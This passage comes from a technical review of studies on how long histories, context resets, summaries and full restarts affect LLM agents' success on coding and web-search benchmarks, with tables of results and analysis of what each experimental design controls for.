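Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, controlled for length when measuring how added context affects coding agents' reading and searching. Agents given up to about 14,000 tokens of code related to the bug used 6.64 fewer reading and searching commands per run, a 32% reduction. Random code of the same length made almost no difference (0.68 more commands). At this fairly modest length, then, agents searched less because the added code was relevant, and its length had little effect.

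Training also changes how much a long history reduces an agent's performance. A smaller model in Froger and colleagues' study, Muse Glimmer-30B, lost 20.2 points in shared coding sessions. After further training on phone tasks in fresh contexts, the loss was 21.9 points. When the researchers instead put roughly 100,000 tokens of earlier work before the same training tasks, the loss shrank to 6.3 points, although none of the training involved coding. A context effect measured on one model may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect on another.

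Mittal ran the reverse experiment, shortening the history without changing the number of operations in each task. Success fell more steeply with the number of operations than it did with the full history, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not context length, causes the decline. But the shortened history kept only recent turns and a summary of the current state, and losing the other information could have outweighed any benefit from a shorter context.

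### A larger environment to explore

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, lengthened the history by enlarging the environment rather than editing the transcript, so that the agent's tools returned more text. In one task, the agent collects final-exam details from a university's course site and from emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The instruction stays the same, but a program can generate more courses, announcements and emails. To measure an environment's size, they ran scripts that fetched everything the agent would need to read, then counted the tokens. They call this count the environment description length.

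The benchmark has 15 tasks at seven lengths, from 8,000 tokens (8K) to 256,000 (256K), with five versions of each task at each length. A score is therefore the share of 75 runs that ended with a completely correct result. These are the scores at five of the lengths:

| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
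| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Zeng and colleagues say that this design isolates the effect of context length because the meaning of the task stays fixed. But the amount of work grows, since more courses mean more exams to find and enter, and one wrong entry fails the run. The required length grows even though the instruction stays the same, much as it did when Chen and colleagues asked for the same judgement about more items.

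As a rough calculation, suppose a 128K environment contains 16 times as much work as an 8K one, and that Claude handles each portion as reliably as it handled the whole 8K task. It would then succeed 0.96¹⁶, or 52%, of the time. Its actual success rate was 34.0%, so compounding could account for most of its fall from 96%. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 predicts 0.5%, but its actual rate was 38.7%. Presumably its failures at 8K were concentrated in a few tasks that it couldn't do at any size, which would make the calculation invalid. In some tasks, the extra text may also be mostly distraction that adds little to record.

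A larger environment is also harder to search. One task asked for every product in an online shop that met certain criteria. The agent fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. In a shop with 80 products, the same request would have returned them all. The researchers think the long tool output led the model to treat the first 100 products as the whole catalogue. That may be right, but an agent with an almost empty context could also fail to check for a second page. Separating the two explanations would require padding the context without enlarging the shop. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped growing at about 96K, so they read a smaller share of the environment as it grew.

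Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, come closer to separating the total amount of text from the amount needed to answer a question, whereas LOCA-bench increases both at once. The team asked models about long records of a guessing game and calculated how many tokens a reader would have to go through to gather the evidence for each answer. With total length held at 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 68.2% on the group of questions that needed about 540 tokens and 25.3% on the group that needed about 11,400. Total length therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the groups also asked about different things in differently formatted records, which may account for some of it.

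Low scores at the largest sizes also partly reflect lost information. The software cut off the oldest text when a run exceeded the model's context limit, which was 200,000 tokens for Claude and 130,000 for DeepSeek.

The best evidence in LOCA-bench that the text in the context itself lowers performance is a test in which models called tools from inside a program and saw only its final result, not the raw tool output. In the same environments at 128K, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. However, a program that loops through every page also searches more thoroughly, so the improvement isn't purely due to a shorter context.

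The scores are out of date. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scroll, a system that keeps tool results in a running Python program and shows the model only what it chooses to print. With Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll scored 86.7% at 256K, 37.4 points above the best previously published agent. This shows that an agent can reliably handle a 256K environment if most of the text stays out of its context. The model and the software both differ from those in the earlier tests, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible for the gain.

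### Scoring each part of a step

Serval's ledger task, described earlier, where the rate of missed duplicates rose, keeps the work much more constant. Qwen3-8B receives 400 records, one per step. For each, it either writes a counter, copies a code and adds two numbers, or flags the code as a duplicate. In a second version, Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before every record. It removed each block from the history after that step, so the padding never accumulated, and at step 100 the typical prompt was only 14% longer than without it.

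| | No block | Irrelevant block |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one counter error | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Risk of a first counter error, per step | 0% | 0.71% |
| Risk of a first duplicate error, per step | 0.39% | 0.48% |
| Steps with an error in copying or adding | 0.77% | 0.58% |

The block clearly broke the counter. Its effects on the other two parts are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

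Scoring whole runs as pass or fail would hide nearly all of the block's effect, because success would be close to zero with or without it. At an error rate of 0.77% per step, only about one run in 20 would get through the copying and adding without a mistake, even with no block.

Giving each step a single label can also mislead. Serval's original scoring program did this, and gave counter errors precedence over copying and adding errors. Once the counter was wrong, the program labeled every later step "counter" unless it was a duplicate or formatting error, even if the sum was also wrong. The block therefore appeared not to affect copying or adding, whether or not it did. After an outside review, Serval rescored every run with a separate mark for each part.

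Even with separate marks, errors can carry forward. With the block in place, 5,072 of 8,000 counter values were wrong, and Serval concludes that the block disrupts the counter far more than it disrupts copying and adding. But each counter value builds on the one before, so most of the wrong values were probably inherited. Until its first slip, the model miscounted on only 0.71% of steps, about as often as it made a mistake in copying or adding. The large difference is that counter mistakes last longer. The block still has a real effect, since runs went from having no errors to all having at least one.

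Text meant to help also caused failures. When Serval put a list of the codes already seen before each record, duplicate errors fell to about a quarter of their usual rate, but the counter failed in all 20 runs. A test that measured only duplicate errors would have missed this harm. Half of the counter failures had begun by step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant block, even though that block was longer.

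Length alone therefore can't explain the damage, and a further test supports this. Serval kept the irrelevant block and, before each record, added a short line stating the last correct counter value. Although this made the prompt longer, the counter failed in none of 20 runs over 200 steps, compared with 15 runs with the block alone and 19 with a neutral line of the same length. The values came from a program that knew the right answer, and an agent in real use would rarely have them. The model was also small and had its reasoning switched off, so larger models that reason before answering may not lose count this way.

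### What each design holds fixed

| Design | What gets longer | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues: inserted web tasks | The transcript | The instruction for the second part | The page the agent starts from |
| Zeng and colleagues: larger environments | The text that tools return | The wording of the task | The amount to find and record, and the effort of searching |
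| Serval: text before each record | The current message | The records, their order and the rules | The layout of each message |
| Froger and colleagues: shared coding sessions | The agent's own earlier work | The issue, the starting code and the tests | The agent's knowledge of the code and its saved files |

Only Serval's design and the shared coding sessions keep the remaining work the same, so a loss can be attributed to the preceding history only in those two. The coding sessions are more relevant to agents, because Serval's task gives the model nothing to explore or decide. Their main weakness would be fairly easy to fix. Before each issue, an agent could receive a history of the same length from a different repository, with its home directory emptied. Comparing that run with a fresh session would show how much a long, unrelated history lowers performance, and comparing it with the ordinary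 shared session would show how much the agent gains from already knowing the code.

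## Clearing the transcript while keeping the work

Lengthening an agent's history shows whether more text can hurt it, and a context reset shows whether it recovers when that history is removed. In a reset, a researcher clears the transcript partway through a job and lets the agent carry on from the same files, accounts and open pages. The agent should then do better if old text was causing its trouble, but not if the cause was a file it had broken, because the reset leaves that file as it was.

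### How to run a reset experiment

1. Run the agent to a checkpoint fixed in advance, such as step 40 of 100 or the end of a stage.
2. Copy the environment state.
3. Continue from each copy with the same model and tools, but with one of three histories: the full transcript, a summary of it, or only the original instructions.
4. Continue several times from every copy, and compare how often each history leads to success.

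The branches need the same remaining budget, so if a run has used 40 of its 100 steps, every branch should get 60. They also need the same state, including files, running programs, logins and the shell's current folder. Information is the hardest to match. To keep the reset from changing the task, every branch has to include everything the user said during the run and any tool results the agent can't obtain again, such as a one-time code.

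To tell harm from text apart from harm from state, the experiment also needs runs that start from correct earlier work:

| | Transcript kept | Transcript cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own earlier work | Ordinary run | Context reset |
| Correct earlier work | Repaired state, old transcript | Clean checkpoint |

If S is the success rate in each cell, then

harm from text = S(own work, cleared) − S(own work, kept)

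harm from state = S(correct work, cleared) − S(own work, cleared).

The harm from text is a net figure, because clearing a transcript removes facts the agent needs along with old errors and false beliefs.

### Correct code, inherited code and inherited conversation

*ChainSWE* fills three of the four cells. It has 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains, 97 of which contain exactly three bugs. Bugs in a chain touch overlapping files, functions or classes. An agent attempts each bug in three modes. In the first, the code contains the projects' own fixes for all the earlier bugs, and the conversation is new. In the second, the code contains the agent's own attempts at those bugs, and the conversation is still new. The third also uses the agent's own code but keeps the conversation from bug to bug. In every mode, the agent has at most 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug.

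Seven models each ran with three ways of managing context: keeping everything, summarising older text once the context passes 50,000 tokens, and handing file viewing and editing to sub-agents. These success rates are averages over all 21 combinations. The figures by position cover only the three-bug chains.

| Earlier code | Conversation | All bugs | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
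| Correct | New for each bug | 58.9% | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| Agent's own | New for each bug | 36.5% | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |
| Agent's own | Kept | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.4 percentage points when agents inherited their own code, and it fell in all 21 combinations. Keeping the conversation as well changed the average by 0.4 points. The later bugs are no harder in themselves, since agents that start from correct code succeed slightly more often later in the chain. On this evidence, nearly all of the loss comes from the state of the code, so clearing the transcript between bugs should help little.

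Ordinary compounding could produce the fall from 56% to 22% along the chain, without the agent getting steadily worse. Suppose one failed fix makes every later fix in its chain fail, and the agent otherwise does as well as it does from correct code. The success rate would then be 55.4% × 62.8% = 34.8% on the second bug and 34.8% × 64.9% = 22.6% on the third, close to the observed 34.9% and 21.9%. The match is partly luck, because agents do sometimes fix a third bug after failing an earlier one.

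Success on whole chains supports the same reading. When agents attempted each bug separately, starting from correct code, they fixed every bug in a chain 20.0% of the time, which is the rate compounding alone predicts. When they worked through the chain on their own code, the rate was 17.0%, a horizon residual of only 0.16. Most of the extra failures must therefore have come in chains where the agent would have failed at least one bug anyway. Inherited damage greatly reduces the number of bugs fixed but has much less effect on how often an entire chain succeeds.

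### How one fix spoils the next

To see how the damage spreads, the researchers looked at agents that kept their full transcript within each bug. Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 (48%) were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when starting from correct code. The researchers call these chain errors and attribute them to the accumulated state. This attributes too much to the accumulated state, because agents' results vary from run to run. If an agent has an even chance of fixing a bug whatever code it inherits, half of its failures will be followed by a success on another attempt. Running every bug twice from correct code would show how often results change by chance.

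In 40% of the chain errors, the agent broke a test that had been passing. In 34% it produced no usable change, and in 25% it left the bug unfixed without breaking anything else. Where the researchers could trace the cause to a single shared file, the earlier fix had usually changed too little, about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

MONAI, a medical imaging library, provides an example of the common case. The project's own fix for one bug changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A test for a later bug then failed, although the agent had made the right change for that bug, because the test relied on the missing edits. The omission is hard to call a mistake if the report contained no request to change the other three files. The correct code frees an agent from its own errors, but it also includes unrequested work that later tests need. The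 researchers acknowledge that a small portion of the failures come from requirements the agent couldn't have inferred. If that portion is larger than they think, the 22-point loss overstates the harm agents do to their own code.

The researchers' choice of chains probably enlarges the loss too. They kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. This sensibly excludes bugs that are too hard, but it favours bugs that are likely to be fixed when the earlier code is correct. In an ordinary set of bugs, more fixes would fail in every mode and the gap would be narrower. Consecutive bugs in a real project also overlap less often than these do.

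### When the conversation helps

Keeping the conversation had almost no effect on average, but one model, GPT-5.5, seems to gain from it. Averaged over the three ways of managing context, its score rose from 42.2% with a new conversation for each bug to 46.8% with the old one. On third bugs, it rose from 28.2% to 37.8%. The other six models' averages changed by no more than about two points.

The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 can reason productively over a longer history. A breakdown by configuration doesn't fit this well:

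| GPT-5.5, own earlier code | New conversation | Conversation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| Older text summarised | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Sub-agents view and edit files | 35.2% | 43.4% |

The model gained only where the software was also shortening its context. With summaries, its rate rose to about the 49.0% it reached with a full transcript and new conversations, but with sub-agents it stayed more than 5 points below that. Perhaps the carried-over text replaced some of the information that summaries and sub-agents had lost. Each rate also has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so one or two differences of this size could appear by chance among 21 comparisons.

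The full-transcript condition is the cleanest test of a reset. Five of the seven models did slightly worse when they kept the conversation, one did slightly better and one didn't change. The average was 39.5% with the conversation kept, down from 40.8% without it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop, 5.5 points.

These histories are short, though. A third bug follows only two earlier conversations, and keeping them adds at most about 16,000 tokens to the peak context. *ChainSWE* doesn't test correct code combined with an old transcript. Froger and colleagues did test this in their shared coding sessions, and the three main models lost 4 to 15 points when the context could grow to almost a million tokens. The two results are compatible if text from a few related bugs is harmless but text from dozens is not.

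### A reset after repeated formatting errors

*ChainSWE* clears the transcript between jobs, while *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) clears it in the middle of a job that is going badly. The study used four bugs from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna often got stuck producing replies that the software couldn't read as tool calls. Three unreadable replies in a row normally end the run, but in the test condition they triggered a reset. The software kept the code unchanged, discarded the conversation, and gave a new instance of the model the original bug report and a short list of the files changed so far. Both conditions had a limit of 60 model calls, with five runs per bug.

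| | Ordinary runs | Runs with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ended by repeated format errors | 90% | 0% |
| Ended by the call limit | 5% | 100% |
| Average cost | $0.038 | $0.059 |

The reset took effect in 18 of the 20 runs. It got the agents working again, but none of them fixed the bug, and the average run cost 57% more. Format failures disappeared, but partly because the event that used to end a run now restarted the conversation.

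Jain and Vedam conclude that a contaminated conversation isn't enough to explain these failures. The reset left any wrong edits in place, so it is a different intervention from a full restart, which the next section covers. But the bugs may have been too hard for this model. It had failed all five 30-call attempts at each of them in earlier tests, so any kind of reset was unlikely to help much.

The comparison also differs from the design above because the ordinary runs stopped when the others got a new conversation, so no run continued past that point with the old transcript. This makes the result more discouraging for resets, because the runs with resets could also use more calls. But the study is small. With no successes after 18 resets, the true success rate could still be as high as 15%, and the 95% interval for the difference between the conditions runs from a loss of 24 points to a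 gain of 15.

### Rebuilding a checkpoint by replay

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent loses when software replaces its history with a summary. The benchmark has 200 tasks: 79 that require searching the web for an obscure answer, 96 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 25 office tasks from a private collection. The researchers recorded a successful run of each task, chose a checkpoint 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, and had a new run finish the task from there.

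Copying a live environment at the right moment can be awkward, so the researchers rebuild it afterwards. For a coding task, a program starts with the untouched code and repeats every tool call the agent made before the checkpoint, in the original order and with the same arguments. This recreates the edited files, installed packages and anything else the commands left behind. The researchers reject a replay if any command fails to finish. They don't require identical outputs, because details such as the time and process numbers will differ, and the new agent never sees the replayed calls. The method works well in a closed sandbox, but on a live system, replaying a call that sent an email would send the email again. A search task has no state to rebuild, because reading a web page leaves nothing behind.

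The budget is matched strictly. If the recorded run took T actions and the checkpoint comes after action b, the new run gets T − b. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the search and coding tasks in every condition, and twelve models took turns writing the summaries, which had to be about a tenth as long as the history. These are the success rates, with the rows for summaries averaged over the twelve:

| Task and starting point | Checkpoint at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
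|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original code, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, rebuilt code, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, rebuilt code, summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search, no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

In coding, much of the progress is in the files. At the latest checkpoint, an agent with no memory of the work finished 71.9% of tasks when it started from the rebuilt code, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original code with the same small budget. Adding a summary raised the rate by another 14 points, presumably because it listed what had already been tried and what remained. At the earliest checkpoint, the summary made no clear difference. Few agents had edited anything by then, so there was less to pass on.

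In search, the agent's progress exists only in the transcript. Clearing it deletes the candidates the agent has found, the ones it has ruled out and its reasons. The agent has to start again, and at the latest checkpoint it has only a quarter of its original actions left. Its 7.4% success rate there reflects the shortage of actions as much as the missing facts, since the same agent had solved all of these tasks when it could work from start to finish. The experiment shows why a reset can look disastrous in search and fairly harmless in coding, even if old text affects the agent equally in both. Each success rate measured after clearing the transcript is based on only 26 to 33 tasks, and different checkpoints used different tasks, so the trends across the table are less reliable than the large differences within a column.

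The benchmark can't show that a reset helps, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs with its history intact. The transcript was evidently doing no serious harm on these tasks, so there was nothing for a reset to fix.

They also didn't test continuations with the full transcript, so the size of the loss from summarising is unknown. Continuations with a summary succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, so the loss would be 43 points if every continuation with the full transcript succeeded. It is probably smaller. The three qualifying runs didn't have to finish within T − b actions of a checkpoint, and more than nine in ten of the failed continuations ran out of actions, so some continuations with the full transcript would probably have run out too.

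### What a summary changes

A summary can lose facts or get them wrong. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the separate pieces of information an agent would need at each checkpoint, about 28 per task, and compare them with the summaries. It rated 69.1% of them as preserved, 25.3% as left out and 5.6% as distorted.

Among failed runs, the agent was 18 points more likely to repeat work it had already done when a summary had left out an important fact. Summaries that presented an unresolved guess as a settled conclusion were more common in runs that stopped early with a failed result (56.7%) than in runs that used up their actions (46.0%). These are only associations among failures, and harder tasks might produce both worse summaries and more repeated work. They are a good reason to include a branch with no history as well as one with a summary, because a bad summary adds false beliefs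 that a blank history would not contain.

The summary may work better when it covers a small, finished piece of work. In *RobotUse*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller in which a main agent gives each subgoal, such as picking up a cup, to a sub-agent with its own context. The sub-agent reports the outcome, the reason for it and anything unresolved, and its detailed history is then no longer visible. The researchers compared this with a single agent that did the same work in one continuous conversation, with the same model, tools and instructions. The divided version succeeded in 54 of 120 simulated episodes and the continuous one in 49, a difference that could easily be chance. The average input to each model call was 4.2 times as long in the continuous version. The reports seem to have kept enough information for the main agent to carry on, but the result is weak evidence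 that the longer text did harm.

### The same information in a single prompt

Conversations without tools test the effect of text more cleanly, because the model has no environment to damage. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one message at a time. In one maths problem, a simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Other tasks included writing code, database queries and summaries.

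Each of 15 models received the same information as the original instruction, split across a conversation, and as a single prompt that listed all the pieces. The single prompt is the matched control, because models would also do badly on it if splitting up the instruction had lost information or made it confusing. They kept 95.1% of their original performance on the single prompt, but lost 39% on average in conversation. The scoring favoured the conversations, because models could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

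The conversation differs from the list in two ways. Its information arrives gradually, and by the end the context contains the model's own earlier replies. One further condition helps to separate these effects. It ran the conversation as before, then repeated every piece of information in a final message. The researchers tested it with two models on four of the tasks:

| Model | All pieces in one prompt | Conversation | Conversation, then all pieces repeated |
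|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4% | 50.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 59.1% | 76.6% |

In the first and last columns, both models had the complete list in their latest message, so neither had to piece the request together from earlier turns. They still scored 18 and 14 points lower with the old conversation in context. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to measuring the harm from text when the information is matched and there is no state to inherit. These figures suggest that a reset that preserved every request would have helped more than repeating the requests in the old conversation.

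The conversations were short, so the harm probably comes from what the text contains rather than its length. In a smaller experiment with the same two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the harm. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their earlier wrong answers. A later training result supports part of this account. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for abstaining when it can't yet answer raised performance on these conversations from 62.6% to 75.1%.

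According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on these newer models and found that the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

The control becomes more complicated when a model can look things up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied it to 750 questions that require combining several facts, using ten models and seven methods of retrieving documents. Without documents, the models' scores fell by 17% in conversation. With them, the loss averaged 11.7% when the system searched using everything the user had said, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. For some retrieval methods, much of the loss already appeared when all the pieces were in one prompt, because the reworded question led the system to retrieve different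 documents. Comparing the conversation only with the original question would have made those failures look like effects of the conversation. Resetting an agent can cause the same problem, since a summary that rewords the task may change what the agent searches for.

Agents that use tools usually receive their whole task at the start, so the losses in these conversations may not carry over to them. But users do change their requests during a job, and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that accuracy then fell by up to about 30% compared with a single prompt. On coding tasks, several agents, including one using GPT-5.1, used up their 100 tool calls. A changed request can also leave behind code written for the old one, so clearing the conversation would remove only part of the problem.

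Laban's team recommends that when a conversation goes wrong, the user ask the model to summarise all the requests, then start a new conversation from the summary. The single-prompt results are roughly the best this could achieve, because the researchers had checked that their lists were complete. A model summarising its own confused conversation might carry its wrong assumptions into the new one.

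## Starting again from scratch

A full restart clears both the transcript and the environment state, and the agent tries the task again. If it then succeeds more often, its old transcript or its broken files may have been hurting its performance. But a restart also gives the agent another attempt, which raises the chance of success even when neither the transcript nor the files did any harm.

### The value of another attempt

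Suppose an agent solves a task within ten steps 30% of the time and otherwise never solves it, because it settled on a wrong idea at the start. One thirty-step run succeeds 30% of the time. Three separate ten-step attempts use the same number of steps and succeed

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

of the time. Restarting more than doubles the success rate, although context length has no effect in this example. Here is the same agent beside three others:

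| Agent | One ten-step attempt | Three ten-step attempts | One thirty-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right idea early or never | 30% | 66% | 30% |
| Works steadily until step 10, then can't finish because of its long transcript | 30% | 66% | 30% |
| Has a 3.5% chance of finishing at every step | 30% | 66% | 66% |
| Never finishes before step 11 but often does later | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The first two agents get identical results, though only the second has context rot. A gain from restarting shows that unfinished runs became less likely to finish as they went on, but it doesn't show why.

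Jain and Vedam give the general formula. If the total budget is B steps and each attempt stops after c steps, then

P = 1 − (1 − F(c))ᵏ × (1 − F(r)),

where F(c) is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within c steps, k is the number of full attempts that fit in the budget, and r is the number of steps left over for a shorter last attempt. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that restarting costs nothing, and that a test reveals when an attempt has succeeded. It also applies to one task at a time. If an agent always solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, its average is again 30%, but three attempts at every task still solve only 30%.

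A similar rule covers a run that is still going. If it hasn't finished after t steps and r steps remain, its chance of finishing is

C = (F(t + r) − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t)),

while a fresh attempt with the remaining steps succeeds with probability F(r). Restarting is better when F(r) is larger than C. At step 10 of 30, the first agent in the table has no chance if it continues and a 30% chance if it restarts. The third has a 51% chance either way. Both have the same record at that point, ten steps without success, so a rule that looks only at elapsed steps can't tell them apart.

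### A cutoff that suited one model

Jain and Vedam applied the formula to recorded runs. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash both made five attempts at each of seven SymPy bugs, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. An outside program tested the code after every action. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each attempt had stopped after 16 calls and a fresh one had used the other 14. They later collected new Luna runs on 12 more bugs.

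| Model and bugs | One 30-call run | Restart after 16 calls | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, original seven | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 |
| DeepSeek, original seven | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 |
| Luna, seven new bugs | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Luna, five harder new bugs | 4% | 0% | −4 |

When Luna solved a bug, it usually did so within about 12 calls. DeepSeek often needed more than 20, so the cutoff stopped many runs that would have succeeded. DeepSeek's large loss reflects how many calls it needs and doesn't show that its long transcripts were harmless.

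Luna's entire gain comes from one run. On one bug, four attempts succeeded within nine calls and the fifth was still failing at call 16. Replacing that fifth attempt with a fresh one adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 percentage points, to Luna's average success. The researchers also picked the cutoff because it did best on these same bugs. When they chose it using six bugs and tested it on the seventh, restarting lowered Luna's average success by 7.3 percentage points.

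Another result shows the retry advantage more directly. On four hard bugs, Luna made 20 attempts with a limit of 60 calls, and one succeeded, at call 17, for a success rate of 5%. The researchers calculated that replacing each attempt with two 30-call attempts would have raised the rate to 9%. All of the gain comes from the one bug that Luna solved, in one of five attempts. Two tries with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance of solving that bug, which averages to 9% across the four bugs. Most of the long runs had ended early after repeated formatting errors, so a second attempt would also have used calls that those runs left unused.

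### Giving up on a run that might succeed

Restarting after a known failure only uses tokens for the new attempt, but restarting an unfinished run also gives up the chance that it would have succeeded. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and framework. A statistical model used the bug report and the agent's early actions to choose half of the runs still unfinished at 20,000 tokens. They stopped these runs and replaced each with another recorded run on the same task, with a total limit of 75,000 tokens. Restarting lowered the success rate by 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points across the four combinations, because each replacement had only 55,000 tokens left.

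Given one successful and one failed run on the same task, the model predicted which was which about half the time, no better than chance. In two of the settings, its restarts still did better than random restarts by up to 2 points, but nearly all of that gain came from not restarting the easier tasks.

Better predictions alone wouldn't be enough. Jain and Vedam consider a monitor that stops 90% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, when half of all runs fail. The monitor lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

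None of this measures context rot, because without a token limit, replacing one random run with another on the same task leaves the average about the same, no matter what effect long transcripts have on either run.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, made the budgets fairer. Bulut cut off two small models' reasoning on maths problems at various points and had the models continue from there. Fresh attempts got as many tokens as the old reasoning and its continuation combined. Continuing beat starting again in all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, by a median of 31 points. But in those cases, continuations from the last cut had already succeeded at least three-quarters of the time, so they favour continuing and show only that old reasoning can be worth keeping.

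Whether continuing or restarting is better also varies between models. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) measures how many fewer maths trials a model solves if it always continues or always restarts, compared with making the better choice at each of seven checkpoints. Muse Spark 1.2 solved an average of 9.74 fewer trials when it always continued and 0.57 fewer when it always restarted. Claude Opus 4.8 did better by always continuing, which lowered its average by 2.24 trials, than by always restarting, which lowered it by 3.14.

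### Discard-All in web search

Clearing a search agent's context is nearly the same as a full restart, because search agents usually change no files. Many search agents clear their context automatically with a method called Discard-All. When the transcript reaches a set length, the software deletes it and the agent begins again from the original question. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a score of 67.6% with this method on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. Running separate attempts in parallel did about as well but took many more steps.

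*AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared Discard-All with ordinary runs on 200 BrowseComp questions. An ordinary run ended when the agent answered or filled its 128,000-token context. With Discard-All, the agent could keep restarting for up to 400 turns.

| Model | Ordinary run | Discard-All |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Tongyi-DR-30B | 48.0% | 58.0% |

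To explain the gains, Feng and colleagues split success into two parts:

success rate = share of questions answered × share of answers that are right.

The researchers call the two parts search efficiency and terminal precision. Ordinary runs usually answered more questions, but more of their answers were wrong. For the two models tested, precision also fell as the researchers let the context grow longer before each reset, even on questions the agent answered at every setting. They attribute this to context rot.

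The first agent in the earlier table would produce the same pattern without any context rot. Suppose it guesses wrongly at step 30 if it hasn't found the answer by then. In a single long run, it always answers and is right 30% of the time. If it restarts every ten steps, it answers 66% of the time and is always right, because restarting removes the long, unlucky runs that end in guesses. Comparing only questions answered under both methods doesn't fix this, because restarting still selects the lucky attempts at those questions.

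Results on harder questions fit this account. Feng and colleagues looked separately at questions long enough to trigger every method of shortening the context. Tongyi had 45 such questions. With Discard-All, it answered 11 and got nine right, a precision of 82%. When the software summarised the old text instead, Tongyi answered 35 and again got nine right, a precision of 26%. Discard-All therefore led to fewer wrong answers but no more right ones. GPT-OSS also got the same number right with both methods, and DeepSeek got 24 right with Discard-All and 22 with summaries. The old text may still have done harm, offset by the useful facts in the summaries.

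Feng and colleagues accept that retries are part of the explanation. If one attempt reaches an answer with probability η, they estimate that at least one of N attempts will do so with probability 1 − (1 − η)ᴺ. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) suggests that Discard-All works as a "test-time pass@k strategy", meaning several tries at the same question. On 200 BrowseComp questions, that model scored 49.5% with 86 steps, 57.0% with summaries and 131 steps, and 66.0% with Discard-All and 302 steps. The extra steps could account for much of the gain.

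Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, write the retry explanation as

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K,

where each q is the chance that an attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. On 700 questions from four search benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.0% with its full history and 73.7% with Discard-All. About two-thirds of the gain came from the 200 BrowseComp questions, and on one benchmark Discard-All did slightly worse. Their version of Discard-All keeps the most recent turns, so it isn't quite a full restart.

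Su and colleagues call retries a plausible explanation for the gain but don't claim to have shown it. The formula can't show whether retries caused the gain, because it holds whether or not old text does harm. If old text does harm, clearing it lowers the later q values, but the experiment measures only the final success rate. Retries could still explain the gain even though Discard-All used fewer new tokens than full histories on all four benchmarks, because three short attempts can beat one long run of the same total length.

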